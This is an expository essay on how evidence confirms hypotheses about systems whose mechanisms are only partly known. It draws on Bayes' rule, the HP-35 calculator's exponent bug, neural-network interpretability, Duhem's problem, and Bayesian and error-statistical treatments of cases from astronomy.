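# Confirming hypotheses about systems whose mechanisms are only partly known

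## What it means to confirm a hypothesis about a system

In the philosophy of science, evidence confirms a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before. Confirmation comes in degrees and falls short of proof. A positive blood test confirms the hypothesis that a patient has a disease, and a thousand right answers confirm the hypothesis that a computer program can do arithmetic, but either hypothesis may still be false. Confirmation is harder to judge when the hypothesis is about a system, such as a body, a star, a machine or a program, and nobody fully knows how that system works. Investigators can observe the system's inputs and outputs, and perhaps some of its parts, and they have to decide how much those observations justify them in believing about the rest.

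### Bayes' rule

The standard tool for such questions is a theorem named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 is the same as odds of 3 to 1. The other ingredient is the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. (In ordinary English "likelihood" could as well mean the probability of the hypothesis, and confusing the two is a common mistake.) For a hypothesis H and evidence E, with P(H | E) standing for the probability of H given E, the rule is:

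P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The odds of hypothesis H after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) considers the hypothesis that J. Doe, an American picked at random from those alive on 1 January 2000, died during that year. About 2.4 million of 275 million Americans did, so the prior odds are roughly 1 to 114. If we then learn that Doe was 75 or older, the odds rise, because 57 per cent of those who died that year were that old, compared with 5.6 per cent of those who survived. The likelihood ratio is about 10, which makes the new odds about 1 to 11 and raises the probability that Doe died from 0.9 per cent to 8.2 per cent.

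So the evidence confirms that Doe died, even though Doe probably lived. This sounds odd only because people usually use "confirmed" to mean "shown to be true". Some philosophers have stayed closer to that usage and counted a hypothesis as confirmed when its probability on the evidence is high, which Rudolf Carnap called firmness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) illustrates the difference between high probability and increased probability with a very rare disease, which can remain improbable after a positive test even though the test has made it much more probable. The increase is more useful for judging tests because it isolates what the test contributed from what people believed beforehand. Two doctors who disagree about how common a disease is can still agree about the likelihood ratio of a positive result.

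Under this rule, a ratio above 1 confirms the hypothesis and a ratio below 1 counts against it. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however much evidence of the same sort accumulates. If a result confirms a hypothesis, the opposite result would have counted against it, so an examiner who would have read either outcome as support has learned nothing from the one that occurred. The rule also works with a specific rival hypothesis in place of not-H, and then shows how the evidence changes the odds between the two.

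Likelihoods depend on auxiliary assumptions as well as on the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out that a white cell count bears on a diagnosis only through assumptions about how each candidate disorder affects white cells and how the laboratory counts them. Because every test relies on such assumptions, it raises Duhem's problem of how to tell whether the hypothesis or an assumption is wrong when a prediction fails.

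### Three kinds of hypothesis

People who test a system usually want to know one of three things. The first is what it does on given inputs, such as whether a particular calculator shows 7.389056099 for e². The second is what it would do under other conditions, such as on inputs nobody has tried. The third is how it produces its behaviour, which is a question about its mechanism: the parts that produce the behaviour, what they do to produce it, and how they are organised.

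Evidence of what a system does can leave open how it does it. Suppose someone keys a thousand numbers into an HP-35, the first shirt-pocket scientific calculator, released by Hewlett-Packard in 1972. They press the eˣ key each time and find that every answer agrees with printed tables. This establishes what the machine did on those thousand inputs, but it is very little evidence of how the machine did it. David Cochran, who designed the algorithms, considered power series, polynomial expansions, continued fractions and Chebyshev polynomials before choosing a method of repeated shifting, adding and subtracting that goes back to Henry Briggs in 1624 (Cochran 2011, *The HP-35 Design*). Any of these methods, carried far enough, would have displayed the same digits. The correct digits are therefore about as probable under one method as under another, so the likelihood ratio between them is close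 to 1.

Timing the HP-35 might have been a better test of its method, because Cochran rejected the alternatives for being too slow, and a user can observe slowness. Behaviour is evidence about mechanism wherever rival mechanisms predict different behaviour. According to *Reversing Sinclair's amazing 1974 calculator hack*, the Sinclair Scientific of 1974 fitted its program into half the memory used by the HP-35's by giving up accuracy and speed. Its owners could have guessed from the answers alone that it worked differently inside.

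Cognitive scientists often make the same distinction using the neuroscientist David Marr's terms. The computational level is the task a system solves, and the algorithmic level is the representations and procedures it uses to solve it. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) applies this distinction to AI, warning that a model may match people at the computational level while differing from them at the algorithmic level.

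The thousand correct answers are some evidence about the inputs nobody tried, and Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much. If the rival hypothesis is that the machine errs on one input in a hundred, scattered at random, a thousand correct answers in a row would have a probability of about 0.00004. The likelihood ratio in favour of a faultless machine is then over 20,000, which all but rules out the rival. If the rival is that the machine errs on one input in a million, the probability is 0.999 and the ratio is 1.001, so the same answers are almost no evidence against it.

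Early HP-35s had a fault much closer to the rare sort. A user who entered 2.02 and pressed ln and then eˣ, two operations that should cancel out, got 2. Hewlett-Packard had sold about 25,000 machines before the problem became known. Decades later, an enthusiast named Jacques Laporte analyzed the program and worked out the cause, which he explains step by step in *THE BUGS in HP 35 early ROM* (2006).

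To find eˣ, the calculator breaks x into a sum of stored constants (ln 2, ln 1.1, ln 1.01, ln 1.001 and so on). It subtracts each constant as many times as possible and counts the subtractions. It then builds the answer by multiplying by 2, 1.1, 1.01 and so on according to the counts, which takes only shifts and additions. Since 2.02 is 2 × 1.01, its logarithm should be one ln 2 plus one ln 1.01. But the machine had rounded the logarithm to fewer digits than the stored constants. After subtracting ln 2, it was left with 0.009950330847, slightly less than its stored value for ln 1.01, 0.0099503308509. It therefore couldn't subtract ln 1.01 and used smaller constants instead, nine of one, nine of the next and five of the one after. These unusual counts, together with meaningless digits left in the remainder, overflowed a register in the second stage. A carry was lost, so the calculator returned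 2 instead of 2.02.

The repair consists of two instructions that wipe the seven rightmost digits of the remainder. When Laporte blanked them out in a copy of the repaired program, it gave the wrong answer again. Blanking them out was an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a system to see what else changes. Once he understood the mechanism, he could also predict which other inputs would fail. On a faulty machine, typing in the digits of ln 1.01 and pressing eˣ gives 1, but computing ln 1.01 and then pressing eˣ gives the correct 1.01, because the outcome depends on the twelfth or thirteenth digit.

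Someone who knows a system's mechanism may still not know how the system will behave. Cochran had designed both the algorithms and the instruction set, and his colleagues had run all the algorithms in simulation. But when they lent a prototype calculator to Fred Terman, a former dean of engineering at Stanford, he asked it for the tangent of 90 degrees and the display started blinking because the program had divided by zero.

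### Neural networks

Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are today's most discussed systems whose mechanisms are only partly known. A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each made of many units. In a simple network, a unit multiplies each number it receives by a stored number, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. For example, if a unit receives 2 and 3 and its stored numbers are 0.5 and −0.2, it outputs 0.4. The stored numbers, called weights, stay the same from one input to the next, while the numbers the units compute, called activations, change with the input.

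Training sets a network's weights. It starts from more or less random values, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, and repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. A language model's basic task is to predict the next piece of a text. The designers therefore choose the learning procedure but don't specify what the network learns from it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point at the start of their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

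Most language models use a design called the transformer, which keeps a list of numbers for each word or word fragment in the text. In every layer, components called attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another. Each head computes how much to copy from each position. A second kind of component then transforms the information at each position separately. Both kinds add their results to the numbers already in the list, and later layers use the sums as input.

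Anyone who has the file of weights can compute every activation for any input. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that this is not enough to know how the network works. Fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, and although all of them can be inspected, nobody could say how it told a cat from a dog except by pointing at the weights and the arithmetic.

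Lillicrap and Kording's explanation was that understanding a network requires a compact description, and there may not be one. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a comparable set for Go, and a network that recognises everyday objects has learned a great many facts that no short formula contains. This argument concerns whole networks, and they left open whether someone would eventually find a compact description of one. It has less force against the aim of describing only the part of a network that produces one behaviour.

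Someone can have the full listing of even a small program without knowing how it works. The HP-35's program had 768 instructions. Laporte had all of them and had already found the two that mattered when he admitted that he did not yet know why they mattered. Working that out took him another day or two. A language model may have billions of weights, without the labels and routines that a human programmer leaves. Using another AI to interpret them does not remove the difficulty. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a language model given a network's raw weights worked out local facts quite well, such as roughly how many training steps the network had undergone. When it had to say what the weights were for, it relied on networks and datasets it already knew.

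A network's behaviour is not enough to identify its mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained thirty small networks to track whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. All thirty reached 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers then swapped the activations of chosen units for those from a different input, to find the smallest group of units that carried the answer. This group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They found the same kind of variation in language models that differed only in the random elements of their training.

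The same paper also presents two networks built so that their outputs give a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Signals loop back in one network and run straight through in the other, but for every input, both networks give each output with the same probability when the experimenter reads it, so no number of these readings can favour either hypothesis about the wiring. Recording a single unit inside the network, even with an imperfect sensor, gives a likelihood ratio of 20 after about seventeen trials.

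### Two ways of gathering evidence

Behavioural evaluation means testing a system by giving it inputs and judging its outputs. For language models it includes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or unwanted responses. Evaluators use these tests to measure abilities such as mathematics and programming, and tendencies such as flattering the user. Barez and colleagues formally describe the evidence as a finite set of input-output pairs. The evaluator treats the model as a black box and needs no access to its weights or activations.

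Interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal states and computations to explain what it does. Some researchers record activations and train a small classifier, called a probe, to see what information it can read from them, such as whether a word is a noun. Others intervene by switching off a component or replacing its activations, and observe how the output changes. Barez and colleagues reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that examines the internals and also uses interventions to support causal claims. Such work often tries to identify a circuit, a small part of the network whose components, such as attention heads, and connections together produce a particular behaviour.

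## Why no hypothesis is tested alone

Suppose the person checking the HP-35 against printed tables had found an answer that differed from the table. The calculator could have been wrong, but the table could also have had a misprint, or the person could have pressed the wrong key. The hypothesis that the calculator correctly computes eˣ predicts a match only if the table is accurate and the person makes no mistake. These further claims are called auxiliary assumptions. The comparison is a joint test of the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumptions.

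Duhem's problem is the question of which claim to blame when a joint test fails. It is named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916), who held that experiments in physics never refute a single hypothesis, only a group of them. The claim was new when he first published it in 1894 (Brenner 1990, *Holism a Century Ago*).

### Duhem's argument

A hypothesis H yields a prediction O only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ. If O turns out to be false, at least one of these claims is false, but the failure alone does not show which:

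If H, A₁, … and Aₙ are all true, then O is true.
O is false.
Therefore H, A₁, … and Aₙ are not all true.

This conclusion is weak. For example, a hypothesis and nine assumptions, all independent of one another, can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, and a failed prediction rules out only the combination in which all ten are true.

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), Duhem argued that physicists cannot avoid auxiliary assumptions, because they need theory even to adjust an instrument or interpret a reading. One of his examples is an experiment on polarised light, which physicists then understood as a vibration in a single direction across the ray. Franz Neumann held that this direction is parallel to a reference plane called the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a suitably polarised beam striking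 glass at 45 degrees would interfere with its own reflection and produce light and dark bands. He found no bands on his photographic plate and concluded that Neumann was wrong.

But Wiener had also assumed that light vibrates at right angles to the ray, that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the light's intensity, and that the effect on the plate shows that intensity. Henri Poincaré pointed out that Neumann's claim is consistent with Wiener's experiment if potential energy measures the intensity instead.

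### Crucial experiments

Duhem's problem also affects crucial experiments, which set two rival hypotheses against each other. The English philosopher Francis Bacon named them after the signposts at crossroads. They are supposed to work by elimination: if only two hypotheses are possible and the result refutes one, the other must be true.

The most famous example is a test between two theories of light. In Newton's theory, light consists of tiny projectiles, which transparent materials attract or repel at close range. This implies that water's refractive index, about 1.33, equals the speed of light in water divided by its speed in air, so light should travel a third faster in water. The rival wave theory inverts this ratio, so light should travel a quarter slower in water. Léon Foucault compared the two speeds using a rotating mirror and found that light is slower in water. François Arago,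 who had proposed the comparison, thought that such a result would settle the matter in favour of waves.

Duhem disagreed, partly because Foucault had tested the whole of Newton's optics, including its assumptions about the forces between light and matter. He thought physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had wanted to. He also pointed out that refuting one hypothesis proves another only when no third is possible. Geometers can use this kind of proof because either a theorem or its negation is true, but physicists can never be sure they have thought of every hypothesis. James Clerk Maxwell had already proposed another, that light is a periodic electrical disturbance.

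Duhem thought that Foucault's result should have changed some people's minds. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the projectile theory for years by adding corrections and extra assumptions, and he gave it up after the experiment. In Duhem's view, logic did not force Biot to give it up, but holding out any longer would have been unreasonable.

### Uranus and Mercury

*The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies, 1995) compares two cases from astronomy that show how hard it can be to know what to blame when a prediction fails. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Uranus was not following the orbit that astronomers had calculated using Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravity. Their calculation also assumed, among other things, that only gravity acts on the planets, that the Sun is far heavier than any of them, and that there was no unknown planet large and near enough to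 matter. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier suspected an unknown planet and worked out what mass and position it would need to have. In September 1846, observers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted place.

Mercury's orbit also didn't quite match Newton's theory. Its perihelion, the point in the orbit closest to the Sun, was advancing slightly faster than the theory predicted. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but nobody could find it. In 1898, Simon Newcomb put the discrepancy at 41.24 arcseconds per century, give or take 2.09. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so the discrepancy would take about three million years to add up to a full circle. In 1915, Albert Einstein proposed general relativity as a replacement for Newton's theory. It implies an extra advance of 42.89 arcseconds per century, which is within Newcomb's margin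 of error, so the mistake was in the theory of gravity and not in the list of known planets.

Before anyone had searched for Vulcan, it was sensible to suspect an unseen planet. The same idea had worked for Uranus, and so small a discrepancy seemed to need a small correction rather than a new theory of gravity. The failure to find Vulcan was not conclusive, because the search depended on assumptions about how bright the planet would be and how well astronomers could see so close to the Sun. The case against Newton's theory became much stronger once a rival theory gave the right figure without an extra planet.

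Duhem imagined two physicists who face the same failed prediction. One keeps the fundamental hypotheses and adds corrections for sources of error, while the other replaces a fundamental hypothesis. Neither makes a logical mistake. Duhem thought that physicists choose between such responses by "good sense", a judgement that goes beyond logic and does not lead everyone to the same conclusion at the same time.

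When a result conflicts with an established principle, physicists usually add a correction rather than give up the principle. If a falling weight does not accelerate uniformly, they blame air resistance rather than mechanics, because giving up mechanics would leave many other results unexplained. But they do sometimes give up a principle. People assumed for thousands of years that light travels in straight lines through a uniform medium, and physicists eventually abandoned this assumption to explain diffraction, the slight spreading of light around edges.

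Gillies accepts that scientists need good sense but thinks Duhem named the difficulty more than he solved it, since he did not explain what good sense consists of. Gillies adds that Duhem had little good sense as a physicist. Duhem rejected atomism and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and in 1915, the year general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit, he published a wartime booklet dismissing relativity as an aberration of the German mind.

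### Duhem's claim and Quine's

Duhem meant his argument to apply to physics. He contrasted physics with physiology, where someone who cuts a certain root of a spinal nerve can simply observe whether part of the body loses movement but keeps feeling. He conceded that physiologists who use a thermometer or a galvanometer take the physics of these instruments on trust. Ariew (1984), in *The Duhem Thesis*, reads Duhem as making an empirical claim about the stage that physics had reached, which he would have narrowed if shown counterexamples.

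Gillies thinks Duhem was right to limit the claim that hypotheses cannot be tested alone, but put the limit in the wrong place. Physiology and chemistry probably contain hypotheses that cannot be tested alone, and physics contains some that observation can refute directly, such as Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. If a planet's observed positions do not lie on such an ellipse, the law is false. But even this test depends on telescopes correctly showing where the planets are, so Kepler's law and Newton's theory are better distinguished by how many assumptions their tests need and how doubtful those assumptions are.

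In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1951) made the far wider claim that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". He compared our beliefs to a field of force that meets experience only at its edges. When an observation conflicts with our beliefs, we have to change some of them, but we have a lot of choice about which. We would sooner give up the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street than a law of physics, but only because we prefer to disturb the rest of our beliefs as little as possible. Quine thought that even logic was open to revision, and noted that someone had already proposed simplifying quantum mechanics by giving up the law of the excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its negation is true. He was mainly arguing against the idea that some statements, such as "all bachelors are unmarried",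 are true purely because of what their words mean, so that no experience could count against them.

Gillies objects that a test involves far less than the whole of science. Adams and Le Verrier needed many assumptions to calculate the orbit of Uranus, but not that bees make honey from nectar. Quine himself later wrote, in a passage that Ariew quotes, that theoretical sentences are tested against evidence in "more or less inclusive aggregates", a view much closer to Duhem's.

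However, Gillies sides with Quine on mathematics and logic. Duhem believed that common sense had established Euclid's geometry for good. He argued that prehistoric hunters already knew that a drawing of a reindeer can have exactly the animal's shape at a smaller size, which is possible in general only if Euclid's parallel postulate is true. But general relativity, which explained Mercury's orbit, uses non-Euclidean geometry to describe physical space.

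### Whether any hypothesis can be saved

Quine also wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we change enough of our other beliefs. This does not follow from Duhem's argument, though people often attribute it to him. Duhem claimed that a failed prediction does not show which of the jointly tested claims is false. The stronger claim is that for every hypothesis H and every possible observation O′, there are assumptions A′ that, together with H, predict O′.

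The difference matters because some sociologists of science relied on the stronger claim. They argued that if scientists can keep any theory whatever the evidence, then social factors must explain which theories they accept. The philosopher Larry Laudan complained that a "motley coalition" of philosophers and sociologists had drawn dire conclusions about scientific method from such arguments.

Grünbaum (1960), in *The Duhemian Argument*, objected that logic does not guarantee that suitable assumptions A′ exist, so anyone who says that a hypothesis can survive a particular result has to produce them for that case. He required the new assumptions to be non-trivial. Otherwise an astronomer could save Newton's theory just by adding the assumption that Mercury moves as observed, and the theory would contribute nothing to the prediction. The search for Vulcan illustrates his objection. An unseen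 planet would have been a non-trivial way to save Newton's theory, but the planet did not exist, and logic did not guarantee that there was another way. Grünbaum also offered a counterexample from the testing of the geometry of physical space, where he argued against Einstein's version of Duhem's view.

Several philosophers replied that Grünbaum had refuted something Duhem never said. Ariew and Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, both argue that someone can consistently deny that experiments conclusively refute single hypotheses without believing that every hypothesis can be saved. Duhem's text supports them. He wrote that the cautious physicist and the bold one may each be satisfied if their repairs agree with experiment, but he did not promise that the repairs would agree. He was confident that the projectile theory of light could have survived Foucault's experiment,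 but he was judging only that theory.

Others defended the stronger claim, including Bradley Munro in a 1976 dissertation, *The Philosophical Significance of Quine's D-Thesis*. But Quine, in a letter to Grünbaum that Ariew quotes, called the objection persuasive and said that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial". Duhem's claim survives Grünbaum's objection, but it does not justify keeping a favourite hypothesis just because some auxiliary assumption might be false.

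### Sharing the credit for success

When a prediction comes true, it supports the hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions together, and the result alone does not show how much support each receives. A similar difficulty arises among the parts of a single hypothesis. Suppose someone draws a card at random from a full pack, and the hypothesis is that it is the king of hearts. If we learn that the card is red, the probability of this hypothesis doubles, from 1/52 to 1/26. The probability that the card is a heart also doubles, from 1/4 to 1/2, but the probability that it is a king stays at 1/13. The evidence therefore confirms the hypothesis as a whole, but not the part about the card being a king.

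If we then learn that the card is a heart, the probability of the king of hearts rises to 1/13 and can go no higher until we learn something about the card's rank. The same limit applies to any hypothesis h that implies a claim c. Since h cannot be more probable than c, evidence e that leaves the probability of c unchanged cannot raise h above it:

P(h | e) ≤ P(c | e) = P(c)

Boge, in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination* (2025), uses this limit to challenge scientific realism, the view that the success of mature theories gives us good reason to believe what they imply about the world, including the parts we can't observe. Maxwell's equations, for example, imply that certain kinds of electromagnetic fields and currents exist, and specify how these are related. The claim that they exist doesn't predict any instrument readings by itself, and neither do the relations without specifying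 what they relate. Only the combination makes predictions, so evidence can support either part only by supporting the whole. Boge finds the same pattern in plate tectonics, where the jigsaw fit of the continents is evidence of rigid plates only if the plates move.

A theory's success can still make one of its parts more probable but, according to Boge, only if the evidence supports the theory more strongly than any rival without that part. Boge argues that at least one such rival is usually supported just as well or better. If so, evidence cannot usually make a theory more credible than its least credible part was to begin with, and people's belief in the theory depends largely on what they already thought. They can still trust it as a tool for making predictions.

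Realists can answer that some claims have survived when scientists replaced one theory with another, which suggests that the evidence for all those theories supports these claims in particular. Boge replies that realists are then using survival itself as evidence, although survival is a fact about the history of theories, not about the things they describe. Realists would have to accept this disputed kind of evidence or find another answer.

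The force of this challenge depends largely on whether equally well-supported rivals are really so common. The change in a part's probability is the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all the theories that contain it. In the card example, the king of hearts gained 1/52 and the other three kings together lost 1/52, so the changes cancelled out. They need not cancel out for a scientific theory. If every serious rival that lacks the part predicts the evidence badly, the part can become much more probable. Boge admits that the challenge is less sharp for plate tectonics than for Maxwell's equations, and it is hard to name a present-day rival that explains the continents, earthquakes and volcanoes equally well without plates.

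### The logical problem and the scientists' problem

Duhem's problem has a logical form and an epistemic form. In the logical form, investigators know only that a group of claims implied a prediction and that the prediction failed. This form has no solution, because any one or more of the claims could be false. Scientists face the epistemic form, which takes into account what else they know. They usually know more about the system, the instruments and the support for each assumption, and they can often find out more.

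The astronomers who puzzled over Uranus knew that Newton's theory had worked well for the other planets. They had known about Uranus itself only since 1781, so it was easy to believe there was another planet they hadn't noticed. They could also check this separately by pointing a telescope at a particular place in the sky. Any rule for dividing credit and blame among hypotheses, including the Bayesian ones, needs this kind of information.

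How well investigators can examine the parts of a system separately depends partly on their access to it. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. Duhem thought that a physicist with a faulty theory was more like a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and has to infer the cause of an illness from its effects on the whole body.

Investigators can also choose tests that need fewer assumptions. An HP-35 calculator owner who entered 2.02, pressed ln and then eˣ, and got back 2 could tell that something was wrong without consulting a printed table, so a misprint could not be to blame. Repeating the keystrokes would all but rule out a keying error.

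## How credit and blame are divided

When a joint test fails, some of the claims involved usually look more suspect than others. Philosophers have proposed several ways to work out how much to suspect each one. Much of the debate has centred on Bayes' rule and one example from nineteenth-century astronomy.

### The Moon's acceleration

Records of ancient eclipses suggest that the Moon has been speeding up slightly over the centuries. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this, and astronomers celebrated the result as strong evidence for the theory. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. Once he had corrected it, the theory no longer agreed with the observations, but astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argued that both reactions were reasonable.

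The prediction depended on the auxiliary assumption that nothing was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Astronomers used that rotation as their clock, so if tidal friction was slowing it, the days were getting longer and the Moon would seem to speed up even if it did not.

Call Newton's theory h, the auxiliary assumption a, and the observed acceleration e. Dorling guessed how a typical astronomer would have bet before learning that the three conflicted. He gave h a probability of 0.9 and a a probability of 0.6, and treated them as independent. He also needed the likelihood of e under each combination of the two:

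- If h and a are both true, the likelihood is 0, because together they rule e out.
- If a is false, it is 1/20, whether or not Newton's theory is true. An unknown disturbance could have many different effects, and Dorling gave it a one in twenty chance of acting in the right direction and matching the observed figure to within 10 per cent.
- If h is false and a is true, it is 1/1,000. Dorling thought that only about 1/50 of an astronomer's belief in rival theories would go to theories that made the Moon speed up by roughly the right amount. Those theories then had the same 1/20 chance of getting the figure right.

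The fraction 1/50 is so small because the serious rivals to Newton's theory also had trouble explaining the Moon's steady acceleration. Most of them, like Newton's theory, use equations that work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so they do not produce such an acceleration. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel do produce one, but it is usually far too large.

Multiplying each combination's prior probability by its likelihood, and dividing by the total, gives the new probabilities:

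| Combination | Before | Likelihood of e | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h true, a true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h true, a false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| h false, a true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| h false, a false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

The probability of Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003. Almost every plausible explanation of the observation requires the assumption to be false, and if it is false, the observation is equally probable whether or not Newton's theory is true.

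Dorling showed that this result depends much less on the starting probabilities, including the theory's higher one, than on the 1/50. If h starts at 0.6 and a at 0.9, h falls only to 0.56 and a still drops to 0.067. Even an astronomer who started at 0.99 for a and 0.9 for h should end up at about 0.17 for a and 0.75 for h.

If Laplace had been right that h and a together implied the observed acceleration, then on the same figures the probability of h would have risen from 0.9 to 0.996 and that of a from 0.6 to 0.96. The precision of the prediction matters in this case, because a lucky match is less probable when the figure has to be right to within 10 per cent. It makes no difference when the prediction fails, because the factor of 1/20 then appears in all three remaining likelihoods and cancels out.

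A theory loses much more probability when its rivals correctly predict a result that it got wrong. If all the rivals to Newton's theory had firmly predicted the observed acceleration, the likelihood in the third row would have been 1 instead of 1/1,000. The probability of Newton's theory would then have fallen from 0.9 to 0.225, and that of the auxiliary assumption would have risen from 0.6 to 0.75. Mercury's orbit became such a case once general relativity gave the right figure without an unseen planet. Dorling's own example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Rival theories had led people to expect the improvement that took place, so Marx's followers could not reasonably put all the blame on an auxiliary assumption.

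### Strevens's rule

In 2001, the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a rule that needs fewer figures. It uses only the fact that h and a are not both true. If h is true but "h and a" is false, then a must be false, so

P(h | not-(h and a)) = P(h and not-a) / P(not-(h and a)) = P(h)(1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(h and a))

With Dorling's starting probabilities, h and a have a 0.54 chance of both being true, which leaves 0.46 for the other combinations. The probability of h falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46, or about 0.78. Swapping h and a in the formula shows that the probability of a falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46, or about 0.13. The drop is larger for a, which was less probable to begin with.

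The rule shows why checking an auxiliary assumption before relying on it is worthwhile. If investigators had first raised the probability of the assumption, a, from 0.6 to 0.99, the same failed prediction would have cut the probability of the hypothesis, h, from 0.9 to 0.08. If they had been certain of a, the probability of h would have fallen to zero.

When a prediction depends on many assumptions, the blame for its failure is spread across the hypothesis and the assumptions. Suppose a hypothesis with a probability of 0.9 needs nine independent auxiliary assumptions, each with a probability of 0.95. The chance that all nine assumptions are true is only 0.63. After a failed prediction, the probability of the hypothesis falls to 0.77 and that of each assumption to 0.88. Each of the ten claims is still probably true, although at least one must be false.

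Strevens's rule gives the whole effect of the evidence on h only if the evidence bears on h solely by refuting the conjunction of h and a. Once we know that h and a are not both true, the details of what happened must not change the probability of h any further. This requires e to be as probable when h is true and a is false as it is when h is false. For the rule to work for a as well, e must be equally probable under all three remaining combinations of h and a. The Moon example fails this condition, because e was fifty times less probable if h was false and a was true than under either of the other two combinations.

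Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that the condition is much stronger than it appears and that Strevens had oversimplified Duhem's problem by assuming it. Strevens replied that they had misunderstood the rule's purpose. He meant it to isolate the part of the change in probability that comes from refuting the conjunction, leaving any other effects of the evidence to be worked out separately.

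In the Moon example, refuting the conjunction lowers the probability of h from 0.9 to 0.78 and that of a from 0.6 to 0.13. Rival theories could hardly explain the acceleration without a disturbance, and this further fact raises h back to 0.897 and lowers a to 0.003. Strevens's reply is a fair defence of the rule, but an astronomer deciding whether to keep Newton's theory needs the combined effect, and the rule leaves out the part that did most to keep the theory's probability high.

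### Severe tests

In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo (1997) compared Dorling's method to a homework assignment in which the student is given the verdict that scientists reached and has to find probabilities that would justify it. A student who swaps all the figures for h and a will blame the theory instead. People can use the calculation to work out what follows from their opinions, but not to check whether those opinions were any good.

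Mayo also doubted that anyone could supply the figures. One of them is the probability that an astronomer would have given to the Moon's acceleration if Newton's theory were false. To estimate it, the astronomer would have to account for every alternative to the theory, including those nobody has thought of, and imagine not already knowing about the acceleration.

Her main complaint is that Dorling's astronomer becomes almost certain that something is disturbing the Earth's rotation without having measured a disturbance. Scientists normally want positive evidence before they accept an excuse of this kind. Some of the best evidence for tidal friction came much later, when scientists bounced lasers off reflectors on the Moon and found that the Moon was moving away from the Earth by nearly four centimetres a year, as tidal friction implies.

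Mayo proposes instead looking for errors one at a time. In her account, a result is good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test. A claim passes such a test when the result fits it and the procedure would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. This probability measures how well the procedure detects errors, not how much anyone believes the claim.

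Suppose researchers find more lung cancer among people exposed to a substance than among unexposed people, and an excess this large would occur by chance only 1 per cent of the time. The claim that the substance raises the risk of lung cancer has passed a fairly severe test. Now suppose they find no excess, but search the data until they find that the exposed group has higher cholesterol. If they look at twenty unrelated measures, they have about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one equally improbable difference by luck. The cholesterol result may fit the data as well as the lung cancer result, but the procedure that produced it was much more likely to mislead them.

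Mayo thinks that scientists can test auxiliary assumptions without first deciding how much they believe the main hypothesis. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor who cannot dissect the patient. Mayo accepts the comparison but points out that a doctor can still test for a strep infection without listing every other possible cause of a sore throat or judging how probable each one is.

Her main example is the solar eclipse of 1919, when British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun to see how much its gravity bends their light. Einstein's theory predicted twice as much bending as Newton's, and the photographs favoured Einstein. Newton's defenders accepted that the shift in the stars' positions was real but suggested other causes for it. One thought the Sun's outer atmosphere could be bending the light. Another, Anderson, thought the air in the Moon's shadow might have cooled enough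 to act as a lens.

For about three years, physicists debated these suggestions in journals. They usually objected that a proposed cause was too weak to produce the observed bending, and that if it were strong enough, it would have other effects that nobody had seen. Anderson's explanation needed a large drop in temperature, and the temperature had not dropped that much.

The physicist Oliver Lodge had an unusually strong motive for defending Newtonian physics. He believed that a medium called the ether filled space, and that he could communicate through it with his dead son Raymond. Mayo argues that Dorling's method would have entitled Lodge, given his beliefs, to be almost certain that something other than gravity had bent the light. His colleagues instead asked whether the causes he proposed could have produced the effect.

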